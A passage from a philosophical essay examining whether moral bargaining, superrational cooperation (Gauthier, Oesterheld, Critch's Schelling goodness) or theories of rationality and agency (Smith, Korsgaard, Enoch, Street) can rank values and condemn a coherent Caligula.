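Nobody wants to fund the rat experiments. If we ignore them and use each theory's lowest score among the other applications as its disagreement point, the product is 5 × 9 = 45 for the disease and 0 for the cash and the leaflets, so Abdullah should fund the disease project. But if we include them, the disagreement point becomes −50 and 0, and the product is 60 × 10 = 600 for the cash and 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease. Setting each theory's best score to 1 and its worst to 0 and then adding the scores has the same defect, because including the rat experiments changes the winner from the disease project to the cash.

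Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a more natural disagreement point for decisions about money. The person divides her money among the moral theories in proportion to her confidence in each, and without an agreement, each share is spent as its theory recommends. In their example, Jane has equal confidence in a utilitarian theory that favors creating more happy people and a theory on which creating anyone is wrong. Without an agreement, half her money pays for fertility treatment and half for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Spending everything on malaria nets is better according to both theories. It has a value of 3 under each, so the product of the two values is 9 instead of 0, and under this proposal Jane should buy the nets.

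The proposal is harder to apply when she can't divide what is at stake. Suppose she has 10% confidence in a theory on which she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90% confidence in one that forbids it. Under one version, a lottery decides, with a 10% chance that she pushes him. Kaczmarek and his colleagues disagree with one another about whether this is acceptable. Under another version, she should take the option most likely to win the lottery, so she doesn't push him.

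Bargaining over several decisions can also give different results depending on whether the theories bargain over them together or separately. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. She is equally confident in two theories. One gives most weight to preventing extinction and slightly favors killing one person over letting two die. The other gives most weight to not killing and slightly favors helping the homeless. If the theories bargain over both decisions together, each prevails on the one it gives more weight, so Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to preventing extinction. If they bargain over the decisions separately, a coin toss settles each one, and she might kill someone and help the homeless, which is nearly the worst result according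 to both theories.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem, since nobody can plan every decision of her life at once, and they tentatively prefer a version of the rival approach, which averages the theories' scores. Kaczmarek and his colleagues reply that the choice isn't arbitrary, because Jenny should consider the plans she can actually decide on at the time. This rule seems sensible for most people, but two people with the same beliefs might then act differently because one can plan further ahead.

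Unlike the division of the gold, these methods favour some values over others. If Jane is 90% confident in one theory, it determines how 90% of her money is spent. But her confidence has to come from outside the method, such as from arguments for the theory or her intuitions about particular cases. If she were 90% confident that cruelty was good, the same method would put 90% of her money towards promoting cruelty.

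### Leaving out malice

When a group includes someone like Caligula, we may not want to give his preferences any weight. Suppose he and his victim want exactly opposite things. Then no change can benefit both, so every outcome is Pareto optimal, including the one in which he tortures her. They have nothing to bargain about, and what happens depends on who is stronger.

Adding utilities doesn't reliably protect the victim either. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the preferences of a group and each of its members satisfy the axioms, and the group always respects what all its members agree on, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The proof doesn't supply the weights. Suppose we somehow agree on a common unit, and torture lowers the victim's utility by 10 units but raises the utility of each of eleven spectators by 1. With equal weights, the group should prefer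 the torture, because the spectators gain 11 units in total and the victim loses 10.

Harsanyi rejected this. In 1977 he argued that we should exclude antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from the sum. He thought that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. Most people will find this convincing, but it is a moral argument. The spectators' preferences can satisfy all four axioms, and multiplying their utilities by zero is not a change of scale that preserves those preferences.

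To exclude the spectators' preferences but count a nurse's wish that her patients recover, Harsanyi needs the premise that goodwill deserves weight and malice does not. A rule that ignored all preferences about what happens to other people might seem more neutral, since it doesn't mention malice. It would exclude the spectators' preferences and still count the victim's wish not to suffer, but it would also exclude the nurse's wish and count a thief's wish to keep what he stole.

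## Agreements that are meant to yield a shared morality

Harsanyi had to add a moral premise to exclude sadism from the sum. Several writers have hoped to avoid such a premise by arguing that agents with very different aims would all have reason to accept certain common rules, and that these rules are morality or something close to it. If they are right, even Caligula may have reason to accept a standard for judging him.

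The rules that agents agree on could apply to what they want, or only to what they do to each other. Suppose two shopkeepers always give the right change, one because she cares about her customers and the other because he would lose them if they caught him cheating. A rule against cheating treats the two alike, although their values differ. An agreement can rank preference systems only if its rules also cover motives, such as the shopkeepers' reasons for being honest.

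### Cooperating with cooperators

Suppose two traders have promised to send each other goods, and each must decide whether to deliver or cheat. Your payoffs are:

| | The other delivers | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You deliver | 3 | 0 |
| You cheat | 5 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two traders gains by cheating, whatever the other does. If each maximises his own utility, they both cheat and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if neither cheated.

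The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a solution in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which is to become a "constrained maximiser". A constrained maximiser delivers if she expects the other trader to deliver too, and otherwise cheats. More generally, she keeps to terms close to those that rational bargainers would accept, even when she would gain by breaking them. Gauthier thought that becoming such a person is rational because others will then cooperate with you, and that morality is roughly the set of terms she keeps to.

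This works only if people can tell who is a constrained maximiser. Suppose half the population are, and the rest always cheat. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other 90% of the time and otherwise both cheat. When one meets a cheat, she mistakes him for a cooperator 10% of the time. The average payoffs are

constrained: ½(0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) + ½(0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.85
cheats: ½(0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) + ½ × 1 = 1.20

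If constrained maximisers recognise each other only 60% of the time and cheats fool them 30% of the time, they average 1.45 and the cheats average 1.60.

Numbers matter too. Write p for the share of constrained maximisers, r for how often they recognise each other and q for how often a cheat fools them. They do better than the cheats when

2pr > q(1 + 3p).

With r at 90% and q at 10%, constrained maximisers need to make up more than a fifteenth of the population. A lone constrained maximiser among cheats has nobody to cooperate with and sometimes gets fooled, so she would do better to cheat too.

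As with the division of the gold, none of these calculations depends on what the traders want the goods for.

### Carlsmith's four objections

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is willing to grant that constraining yourself can be rational. He first objects that Gauthier's terms come from a bargain nobody made. Suppose an eccentric offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will make you tear out some of your hair whenever anyone shouts "Eureka!" that afternoon. It would be sensible to press it. But if he never made the offer, the fact that you would have accepted is no reason to tear out your hair now.

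Gauthier replied that since we can't hold the bargaining session, following the terms it would have produced brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. This will appeal to people who value voluntary association, but an egoist may not value it. Gauthier could add that people who already share a set of terms avoid haggling and fighting. That gives the egoist a good reason to follow whatever terms the people around him follow, but those may not be the terms Gauthier derives.

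Carlsmith also objects that the theory gives the wrong reasons. Suppose a bored egoist beats up a homeless man for fun. According to Gauthier, the egoist's mistake is ultimately that people disposed to do such things miss out on the benefits of cooperation. This makes it the same sort of mistake as saving too little for retirement, and the victim's pain matters only indirectly.

Carlsmith once thought this objection decisive, but no longer does. Anyone who cares about the homeless man can still refrain for his sake, but Gauthier wanted a reason that would also apply to people who don't care. Gauthier expected that people who cooperate successfully would grow fond of one another, as the members of an orchestra might. That is plausible given human psychology, but an agent that wants only paperclips may never grow fond of anyone.

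The third objection concerns what happens before the bargaining starts. In one example, Big and Little live on an island, and Big beats Little to make him grow food. Big then offers to stop if Little will work voluntarily. Both would gain from this deal, but only because the beatings have made Little's position so bad. Gauthier therefore adds what he calls the Lockean proviso, which forbids a person to make others worse off than they would be in that person's absence, except to avoid ending up worse off himself. Gauthier thinks rational people will refuse to cooperate with anyone who violates it.

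Carlsmith doubts that they will. Little can commit himself to rejecting any deal based on the beatings, but Big can commit himself to rejecting any other deal, which leaves them like two stubborn players in the Ultimatum Game. The proviso also has odd results. If the island would have grown twice as much fruit with only Big on it, Little's presence has left Big worse off, and the proviso may allow Big to coerce Little to make up the loss. Gauthier has a stronger case against threats that hurt both sides, since two people of similar strength would both be better off if neither could make them. But a much stronger person might prefer to keep the ability to make such threats.

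Carlsmith's last objection is the most serious. Suppose Big and Little can each give one happy day to themselves or two to the other. If both give to each other, each gets two. But Big can instead get three happy days by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about himself, he gains more by burning Little than by cooperating with him, so Gauthier's theory gives him no reason not to. If Little had less to offer, a smaller gain would be enough to make burning him worthwhile.

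A powerful friend might protect Little, but only while the friend cares. John Rawls, who also based justice on a hypothetical agreement, could say that Big would reject such rules if he didn't know which of the two he would be. Gauthier can't say this, because his bargainers know who they are. He also can't say, as some other contract theorists do, that our duties to the helpless come from a separate part of morality, because he set out to derive morality from maximising utility alone.

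A careful Caligula could follow Gauthier's rules. He would keep his treaties with neighbouring kings because they can detect a breach and have something to offer him, but he would torture subjects who have nothing else he wants. The rules restrict how he treats the kings but not his desire to make people suffer.

### Cooperating with people you will never meet

Gauthier's agents cooperate because others can see what they are like. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues for cooperation between agents who can't observe or affect each other. He starts from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people each receive a letter and must reply C or D without consulting the others. Replying C gives every other player $2, and replying D gives the sender $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone replies C, but only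 $5 if everyone replies D.

You are $5 better off choosing D, whatever the others do. But suppose the organiser chose all twenty of you because you think alike. Your choice is then evidence about theirs. Let d be the difference between the probability that each of the other nineteen chooses C if you choose C and the probability if you choose D. By choosing C, you can expect $38d more from them, which outweighs the lost $5 when d is above about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. Many philosophers reject it because your choice doesn't cause anyone else's.

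Oesterheld applies the idea to the whole universe. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason as we do but want different things. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and hardly any is left where you live. You could reduce it by one more unit, or use the same resources to create art and friendship that agents elsewhere would value at 100 units. Someone far away who reasons as you do may face the opposite choice, with plenty of art around her and much suffering that she could easily relieve. If you help with what she values, that is evidence that she will help with what you value.

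*Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a summary on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), explains that you should benefit whichever values you are best placed to benefit and expect others who reason like you to do the same, so the agents you help needn't be the ones who help you. The summary also warns that the argument relies on the far from trivial assumption that agents can decide in similar ways while wanting different things. If people's values influence how they reason about cooperation, you can infer little from your own choice about what agents with other values will do. CLR's *Overview* lists later work on the idea under a new name, Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds.

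The next step is to decide how much to help. Suppose two agents each have to choose between 10 units for themselves and 11 for the other. If each gives her own values 20% more weight, she counts her own 10 units as 12 and keeps them. If both weigh the two sets of values equally, both give, and each ends up with 11. Oesterheld concludes that agents should stop favouring their own values altogether and all maximise the same sum,

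u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions of everyone who cooperates and the λs are their weights. He is moderately confident that favouring your own values always wastes some possible gains, but doesn't have a proof. That the compromise should be a weighted sum follows from Harsanyi's theorem about groups.

Each agent can usually maximise this sum locally without knowing what the others are doing, because the good she does in one place adds to the good they do elsewhere. There are exceptions, such as when someone wants at least one proof of a certain theorem to exist somewhere in the universe, since a second proof has no value to him.

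If everyone adopted u*, agents with different aims would all judge their actions by one standard. Of the proposals, this comes closest to a single shared morality, so what goes into the sum matters a great deal.

### What goes into the sum

Suppose there are ten agents in distant places who all reason alike. Some are kind and some are cruel. Each can relieve one unit of suffering, cause one unit, or make one work of art. The kind agents value a unit of relief at 1 and a unit of suffering at −1, and the cruel agents the reverse. Both value a work of art at 0.6. Oesterheld suggests choosing the weights so that everyone expects the same gain from the compromise. If we treat the agents' units as equal, this gives:

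| Kind agents | Cruel agents | Without a compromise | With a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9 relieve suffering, 1 causes it | 8 relieve suffering, 2 make art |
| 5 | 5 | 5 relieve suffering, 5 cause it | All 10 make art |
| 1 | 9 | 1 relieves suffering, 9 cause it | 8 cause suffering, 2 make art |

The middle row resembles a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord, which Oesterheld quotes, that charities on opposite sides of an issue should cancel out some of their spending and give the money to a cause both support. In the bottom row, the same reasoning implies that the only kind agent should stop relieving suffering and make art. She gains by her own values because one of the cruel agents also stops causing suffering. But the other eight continue, and their actions are right by the shared standard.

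The weights are also uncertain. Equal weights require a common unit, and putting everyone's values on a scale from 0 to 1 may leave some agents worse off than if they hadn't cooperated. For example, a millionaire who gave a beggar's aims the same weight as her own would spend half her fortune on them and get little back. Requiring equal gains avoids this, but we still have to decide what to measure the gains against and whether values whose holders have more resources should count for more. Oesterheld thinks they probably should, since those holders would otherwise have less reason to join.

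The right weights can even depend on when the agents settle them. In one of his examples, two agents will each control a distant machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 the reverse. Each can send herself one cake or send the other 1.2 cakes. Suppose the machine turns out to make vanilla:

| | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility |
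|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1 | 2 |
| Weights settled before they know the flavour | 0 | 4.4 |
| Weights settled afterwards | 1.2 | 2.4 |

If the agents settle the weights before they know the cake's flavour, their situations are symmetrical, so they weigh their utilities equally and send all the cake to whoever likes the flavour more. Each then has an expected utility of 2.2, instead of 1.5 without a compromise. If they wait until they know the cake is vanilla, agent 1 has no reason to accept those terms, and they might give her utility double weight so that both gain. Oesterheld recommends settling the weights early, which is good advice for agents who don't yet know what they will learn. But the agents have the same values in both cases, so their values alone can't determine the compromise.

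The computer scientist Gary Drescher has claimed that cooperation of this kind is the basis of morality and lets us derive what we ought to do from facts about the world. Oesterheld recommends the cooperation but disagrees with this claim, because an agent adopts the compromise only to serve the utility function it already has. He compares the agent to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic to stay out of trouble. She has found a new way to pursue her old aims, but she hasn't discovered a reason to be devout.

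He also points out that the argument gives us no reason to help agents who don't reason superrationally, such as young children, animals, and the many philosophers who would reply D to Hofstadter's letter. They benefit only if some cooperating agent happens to care about them. Most people think that a child's pain matters regardless of how the child would answer the letter.

The compromise tells agents what to aim at, but it takes their original values as given and doesn't judge them. How much a value counts depends only on how common it is, what resources its holders have, and how easily others can serve it. A cruel agent who joins has to act on the common standard, and in return the others treat his wish for suffering as one of the things worth promoting. Harsanyi would have excluded that wish for a moral reason.

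### Guessing what everyone would call good

In 2023, Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, introduced the idea of acausal normalcy. He proposed that distant civilisations that can't communicate could still converge on norms by working out which ones most of them would accept, without combining their utility functions. He expected many of these norms to be about respecting boundaries, such as getting someone's consent before entering their home or visiting their planet.

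Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory on the same forum, asked why civilisations would settle on norms of this kind instead of merging their utility functions. Critch answered that merging already requires norms. The civilisations would have to decide whether to add their utilities or multiply them, and what to do about any that had exaggerated their preferences to get a larger share. The trouble with weights in Oesterheld's proposal supports Critch's point.

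Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, makes the idea more precise with a guessing game. The economist Thomas Schelling had noticed that people can often coordinate without talking. If you and a friend have to meet in Paris tomorrow and have no way to agree on a place, you will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each of you expects the other to. In Critch's version, the players have to coordinate on a moral verdict. For a population P and a question Q, such as "Is stealing good or bad?", he defines the Schelling answer as

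S(P, Q) is the most common answer in P if everyone answers separately and tries to give the most common answer, and everyone knows this.

Something is Schelling-good if "good" is the answer when P includes every kind of civilisation that might exist. The verdicts are about what counts for or against an action, other things being equal, so "stealing is bad" allows for exceptions.

His argument about stealing runs as follows:

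1. Anyone with plans needs some control over the resources they depend on, so it is easy to see why a civilisation would discourage stealing.
2. It is hard to describe a civilisation that openly considers stealing good. Its members would spend too much effort guarding their possessions.
3. Intelligent beings everywhere can notice this difference.
4. Each expects the others to notice it, and to expect the same of everyone else.
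5. So when they try to match each other's answers, they will say "bad".

The game produces far more agreement than an ordinary poll. Suppose 55 out of 100 people think hunting is wrong, and all 100 know this. If we ask for their own opinions, 45 will disagree with the majority. If we pay them for matching the most common answer, all 100 will say that hunting is wrong, although nobody has changed their mind. Critch himself insists that "Schelling-good" does not mean "good".

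The right answer can also be hard to find. In one of Critch's examples, 10% of beings say "good" and 20% say "bad", each for a simple reason, while 70% say "good" for a reason too complicated for us to follow. If we considered only the reasons we understood, we would guess "bad", and we might be wrong. Critch admits that he can't rule out a more complicated argument about stealing that would change the answer.

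### Who is playing, and what the question is

One reader who had lived in Paris for most of his life replied that he had first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame. Moral verdicts can vary with the players in the same way. Wei Dai imagined a civilisation of countless agents who all serve one central mind. They might take resources from each other all the time, because asking permission would be slow, without ever thinking of it as a moral matter. If most civilisations were like that, the answer about stealing might be different, or the question might not occur to anyone.

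Critch suggests a way to make the choice of population less arbitrary. One starts with a mixture of beings that seems general enough, asks each being what mixture it would choose, averages the answers, and repeats. He thinks "stealing is bad" would more likely than not survive every round. Another reader worried that the process would become dominated by beings who count only themselves. Nobody has shown which of them is right, and the answer may depend on the starting mixture.

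The verdict can also depend on how the question is asked. A warlike people might punish theft among themselves but admire raids on their neighbours. One critic argued that they would find "Is stealing bad?" an unnatural question, because it combines two different things. If asked separately about stealing from their own group and from outsiders, they might expect everyone to call the first bad and the second good.

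Critch replied that groups are members of something larger, which can prosper through trade or fall apart through conflict, so stealing between groups is stealing on a larger scale. This is convincing for groups that will go on dealing with each other, but much less so for a raid on people who are too weak to retaliate and have nothing to trade. Critch did accept that stealing from outsiders might be better than stealing from your own group.

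His conclusion also depends partly on his definition of stealing, which covers only victims who are "capable of mutual coordination" and only takings that upset expectations about who controls what. A tyrant who seizes half of every harvest on the same day each year arguably upsets nobody's expectations, so we might need a different question to condemn him.

Another reader asked about beings with no power and no powerful friends, and thought the answer would be that it is good to exploit them. Critch disagreed because any being might become powerless one day and would want protection if it did. This is a better answer than Gauthier could give, since Gauthier's Big knows he will never be Little. But a civilisation that is confident of staying strong has little use for such protection. The reader also expected the most powerful aliens we meet first to be even more pragmatic and expansionist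 than we are.

We could ask the players about values directly, for example whether it is good or bad to want others to suffer. They would probably say "bad", because someone with that wish is a dangerous neighbour. But this condemns the wish for what it tends to make people do. The same reasoning would condemn an otherwise harmless passion for collecting furniture, if most collectors were thieves. Caligula could also win this game every time, because he only has to predict what others will say. Critch says explicitly that beings can recognise a norm without endorsing or following it.

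### Doing the right thing for any reason

Oesterheld quotes a comparison by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, that shows why the difference between values and conduct matters. One philosopher, out of concern for others, advises you to be selfish because people who try to improve society only make everyone unhappy. Another, out of concern for you, advises you to be altruistic because nice people get ahead. Their advice is a poor guide to which of them you should trust with a secret that would never get out.

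Someone might still argue that common rules rank values indirectly, because some aims are much harder to pursue under them. A rule against harming people would stop Caligula from getting almost everything he wants, but it wouldn't hinder a gardener. Perhaps the better values are those that fit the rules most easily.

This does rank values, but the ranking depends on which other agents are in the population. In the population of nine cruel agents and one kind one, the kind agent has to give up relieving suffering altogether, while eight of the cruel ones carry on as before. Her values therefore fit worse than theirs under those terms. Similarly, left-handed people find life harder where all the scissors are made for the right hand, because most people are right-handed and not because the right hand is better.

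## From rational consistency to moral realism

What agents can agree on depends on which agents there are. The requirements of rationality apply to every agent, whoever its neighbours are, so they might provide a more general standard for judging values. An argument from rationality to moral realism goes like this:

1. There are facts about what is rational.
2. These facts give every agent reason to have some preferences and not others.
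3. All fully rational agents would end up with the same values.
4. So there are facts about what everyone should value.

If the argument works, the coherent Caligula has made a mistake in his reasoning, even though he satisfies the four axioms. The argument would establish moral facts that don't depend on what anyone actually wants, which is enough to condemn him. These facts would still depend on what rational agents would want, and some realists would want facts that don't depend even on that.

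### Is there a reason to be consistent?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) distinguishes ignoring your reasons from having attitudes that clash. Someone who believes in astrology ignores the evidence, although her beliefs may be consistent with each other. Ravi's beliefs clash if he thinks that all taxes are illegitimate but that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal would tell him to give up the first belief, and an anarcho-capitalist would tell him to give up the second. Someone with no political views couldn't tell him which to give up, but could still see that the two clash. Similarly, the four axioms can be used to identify preferences that clash, but not to decide which of them to give up.

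It is hard to say whether this gives anyone a reason to do anything. Suppose Ava believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. It is inconsistent to believe that you ought to do something without intending to do it, so consistency seems to give Ava a reason to intend to kill everyone. The usual answer is that rationality forbids only the combination of having the belief and lacking the intention, so she can give up the belief instead. But Joseph Raz, who also proposed the test for incommensurable goods, objected that a reason to achieve something is a reason to take any step that helps to achieve it. Forming the intention would make Ava consistent, so on Raz's principle she would still have some reason to form it. Other philosophers reject this principle, which has strange results. For example, it implies that a reason to quieten a crying baby is also a reason to gag it.

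Niko Kolodny (2005) concluded that there is no general reason to do what rationality requires. When we decide what to believe, we look at the evidence, not at whether a belief would match our other beliefs. Broome (2005), in *Does rationality give us reasons?*, reached a similar conclusion. He finds it plausible that we ought to have the ability to be rational because it is useful, but this doesn't give us a reason to do each particular thing that rationality requires.

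So even if the candidate with circular preferences is irrational, as Gustafsson argues, it is unclear why she should care unless she expects to meet someone like the dean.

Defenders of consistency have suggested that it helps us govern our own lives or makes us understandable to other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet shown that such a proposal avoids two objections: that we can sometimes get the benefit without being consistent, and that we don't always have a reason to want it. A woman with one small circle in her preferences about ice cream, for example, can govern her life well despite the inconsistency. Other defenders say that the reason to be consistent is basic and needs no explanation. *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?* argues that anyone who treats reasons as basic should count reasons to be rational among them. Kolodny, however, thinks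 it would be fetishistic to care about consistency for its own sake.

Inconsistency might instead be a sign that you lack good enough reasons for at least one of your attitudes. Ravi's beliefs can't both be true, so he can't have good enough reasons for both. But then he has to look at his reasons for each belief, and consistency adds nothing to them. This account also has trouble explaining cases where each attitude is reasonable by itself but together they are inconsistent. Suppose you have equally good reasons to go to the supermarket and to stay at home. You intend to go and know that you must get on your bike to do so, but you don't intend to get on it. Defenders can reply that you have a reason not to waste effort on a plan you won't carry out.

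*Science-informed normativity*, an essay on a philosophy blog, has a blunter answer, "you lose", for someone who admits to being irrational and refuses to change. Its example is two people who care only about wealth, one of whom has a discount rate one percentage point higher. After a thousand years, the patient one will be about 20,000 times richer. But the impatient one hardly cares about wealth that is a thousand years away, and he may be perfectly consistent, like Ivan, who halved the value of a reward for each year of waiting. We can say he loses only if we judge him by the patient person's standard.

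If nobody has a reason to be consistent, the argument for realism fails. Even a proof that only one set of values was fully rational wouldn't show that anyone should adopt it.

### Companions in guilt

Facts about rationality may still help the realist answer one objection. In 1977, the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that we would need a special faculty to detect them. But the fact that you shouldn't believe a contradiction seems just as strange, since physicists haven't discovered irrationality or wickedness. Philosophers call this reply "companions in guilt", because if moral facts are guilty of being strange, so are facts about rationality. Anyone who accepts facts about what we should believe or prefer therefore can't reject moral facts merely because they are about what we should do.

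Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives a similar reply to a different objection. The philosopher A. J. Ayer thought that moral judgements couldn't be true or false in the way factual ones are, because two people with different ultimate values can keep disagreeing however much they argue. This objection usually relies on the view that we can reason only about how to achieve our ends. But on that view, Railton points out, what it is rational to believe also depends on our ends. Suppose someone cares only about his own comfort and finds the theory of evolution upsetting. No amount of fossil evidence will give him a reason to accept it. So if the possibility of endless disagreement rules out moral facts, it also rules out scientific ones.

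These replies remove objections to moral facts, but they give no evidence that such facts exist. Someone can also reject both moral facts and facts about rationality.

We can check whether a person's preferences form a circle without believing anything strange, just as we can check whether a list of numbers is in order. The strange claim is that she has a reason to remove the circle, whatever she wants. Kolodny and Broome found no grounds for that claim. If they are right, we can accept everything decision theory proves about consistency and still share Mackie's suspicion of facts about what people should value. The companions-in-guilt reply therefore works best against someone who thinks rationality has authority over everyone but morality couldn't.

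Even that person could have other reasons to treat the two differently. *Science-informed normativity* expresses much more sympathy for facts about rationality than for moral facts, because results in fields like probability theory and game theory have increasingly limited what can count as rational behaviour. There are no comparable theorems about whether kindness is better than cruelty.

### Would fully rational agents agree?

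The best-known argument that rational agents would share their values is in Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). According to Smith, something is desirable if everyone would want it if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires as coherent and unified as possible. Suppose a woman wants to help her sick neighbour, her cousin, and a stranger who has fallen in the street. A general desire to help people in need would explain and unify these wishes. Smith thought looking for such desires was part of being rational and would lead people towards agreement. He was encouraged by how much agreement moral argument has already produced, for instance about slavery.

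However, Caligula can unify his desires just as well. He wants to torment a senator, a guard and a baker, and a general desire for others to suffer unifies these wishes.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains that he knew people could have general, coherent and unified desires but still want very different things. He therefore added that desires must not be arbitrary, and took this to mean that everyone whose desires passed the other tests would share them. He thus made agreement a condition for anyone to have reasons at all, and hoped that the condition was met, rather than deriving agreement from consistency.

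*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) examines how much agreement this condition demands. Smith doesn't expect every rational person to prefer beer to wine. He treats a person's preference for wine as part of her circumstances, so a beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to the wine bar. But this works only for tastes, which Sobel, following Gibbard, distinguishes from ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be happy to eat it if he came to like it. He also opposes cruelty, but he wants not to be cruel even if he would enjoy it.

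For Smith's condition to hold, rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are ideals, and on the ideals themselves. This agreement would have to extend well beyond morality. One person wants to dress fashionably only as long as she enjoys it, while another would be ashamed of becoming someone who didn't care. It is hard to see what information or argument would make them agree. Caligula could also treat cruelty as an ideal and refuse a pill that would make him kind.

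Smith requires agreement because he thinks desires that depend on where a person happened to start are arbitrary, and that an arbitrary desire can't give anyone a reason. Sobel replies that we accept such reasons all the time. His preference for chocolate ice cream gives him a reason to choose chocolate, although he could have preferred vanilla without being any less rational. Smith's view also has the odd result that if a woman deliberates perfectly and then learns that other people who did the same reached different desires, she has no reason to satisfy hers.

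A single exception would prevent full agreement. The philosopher Gilbert Harman described a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm his victims and seems to have made no mistake in reasoning. Smith answered that this man is intellectually arrogant, because he sticks to his opinion about what rational people would want when almost everyone else disagrees. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this answer is inadequate. The criminal could certainly be modest enough to admit that most people would want something else if they were fully rational, and still want money at his victims' expense.

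Smith himself now thinks this route is a "dead end". He still believes morality is objective, but he looks for its basis in what it is to be an agent.

### What agency involves

Christine Korsgaard had already tried to derive morality from agency. Her argument, in simplified form, is:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons to act.
2. They find these reasons in descriptions under which they value themselves, such as "mother" or "doctor".
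3. They could give up any one of these descriptions, but they can't act without having some. They need them because they are human, meaning beings who reflect and choose their own ends.
4. So anyone who acts for reasons must value her own humanity.
5. Reasons, like the words of a language, are things that people share, so she must value other people's humanity too.

If this argument is right, Caligula can't consistently torture anyone, because his own actions commit him to valuing his victims. But he can accept the first four steps and reject the last. He values his own power to choose and enjoys taking that power away from others. He understands that his victims have a reason to want him to stop, just as a chess player understands that her opponent has a reason to threaten her queen. It doesn't follow that he shares their reason, so Korsgaard needs to show more than that people can understand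 each other's reasons.

In *Agency, shmagency*, David Enoch (2006) objects to all arguments of this kind, even those whose steps are correct. Suppose Korsgaard shows that nobody counts as an agent without valuing humanity. Caligula can reply that he must then be a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but that doesn't value humanity, and that he doesn't mind. Similarly, if you tell someone that she isn't playing chess unless she tries to checkmate the king, she may say that she would rather play a different game. You would have to show that she has a reason to play chess before you could criticise her. Korsgaard would likewise have to show that Caligula has a reason to be an agent, and the nature of agency doesn't provide one.

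Enoch's target is usually called constitutivism, which *Shmagency revisited* (Enoch 2011) describes as a family of views that try to base what we ought to do on the standards or aims essential to action and agency. Some of its defenders reply that nobody can opt out of agency the way a person can stop playing chess, because asking whether to be an agent is already something an agent does. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to win it. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) defends constitutivism but suggests that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of its standards comes from, and so have overestimated Enoch's objection.

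Paakkunainen (2018) argues in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* that constitutivists don't need to meet Enoch's demand for a reason to be an agent. The nature of agency could give reasons to every agent even if nobody has a reason to be one. This is plausible for other roles. A father can have reasons to look after his daughter even if he had no particular reason to become a father.

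However, these replies protect only standards that an agent can't avoid, and those standards may be too weak to help Korsgaard. Perhaps an agent must take some means to his ends to count as acting, but Caligula does that very well. A standard of valuing other people's humanity would rule him out, but he seems able to plan and act without meeting it. So constitutivists still need to connect the unavoidable part of agency with concern for others.

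Smith's new argument also has to make this connection. Like Descartes, he starts from what we can know by reflection alone. We can know that we exist and are thinking, and Smith argues that this is possible only if we are agents in a world of causes and effects. Agents have the capacities to know what the world is like and to satisfy their desires in it. He concludes that all such agents are subject to deontological requirements, which are roughly duties that can hold even when breaking them would have better results. Caligula has both capacities to a high degree, so the argument depends on the step from having these capacities to having duties towards other people.

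### Values without a shared starting point

Sharon Street, who defended the man who ignores future Tuesdays, agrees with Korsgaard that nothing would be valuable if nobody valued anything, but denies that valuing things commits everyone to morality. On her view, Humean constructivism, whether a person has a reason depends on what follows from their other values, given the facts. Some standards apply to everyone, because a person who claims to want something and knowingly ignores the only way to get it doesn't really value it. But these standards only determine which other values follow from the ones a person already has, and people start with different values.

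On this view, people can still be wrong about their reasons. A man who wants above all to see his children grow up may be wrong to think that he has no reason to stop smoking. Sobel makes a similar point in reply to Smith, who worried that if reasons differed between people, we would talk past each other when we disagreed about them. Two friends who argue about whether the smoker has a reason to stop are discussing the same man's reasons, and at least one of them is wrong.

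Street's view implies that a perfectly coherent Caligula may have the best of reasons to torture people. Many philosophers consider this absurd. Street replies that such a character would be very unlike any real person, so we shouldn't trust our intuitions about him. This is a reason to be less confident in the intuition, but not to think it false.

### Advisers who still disagree

Rational agents might also share some values but not all. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) asks what this would imply for theories on which moral facts consist in what a group of idealised advisers would prefer. His advisers are actual people, imagined as rational, well informed and impartial.

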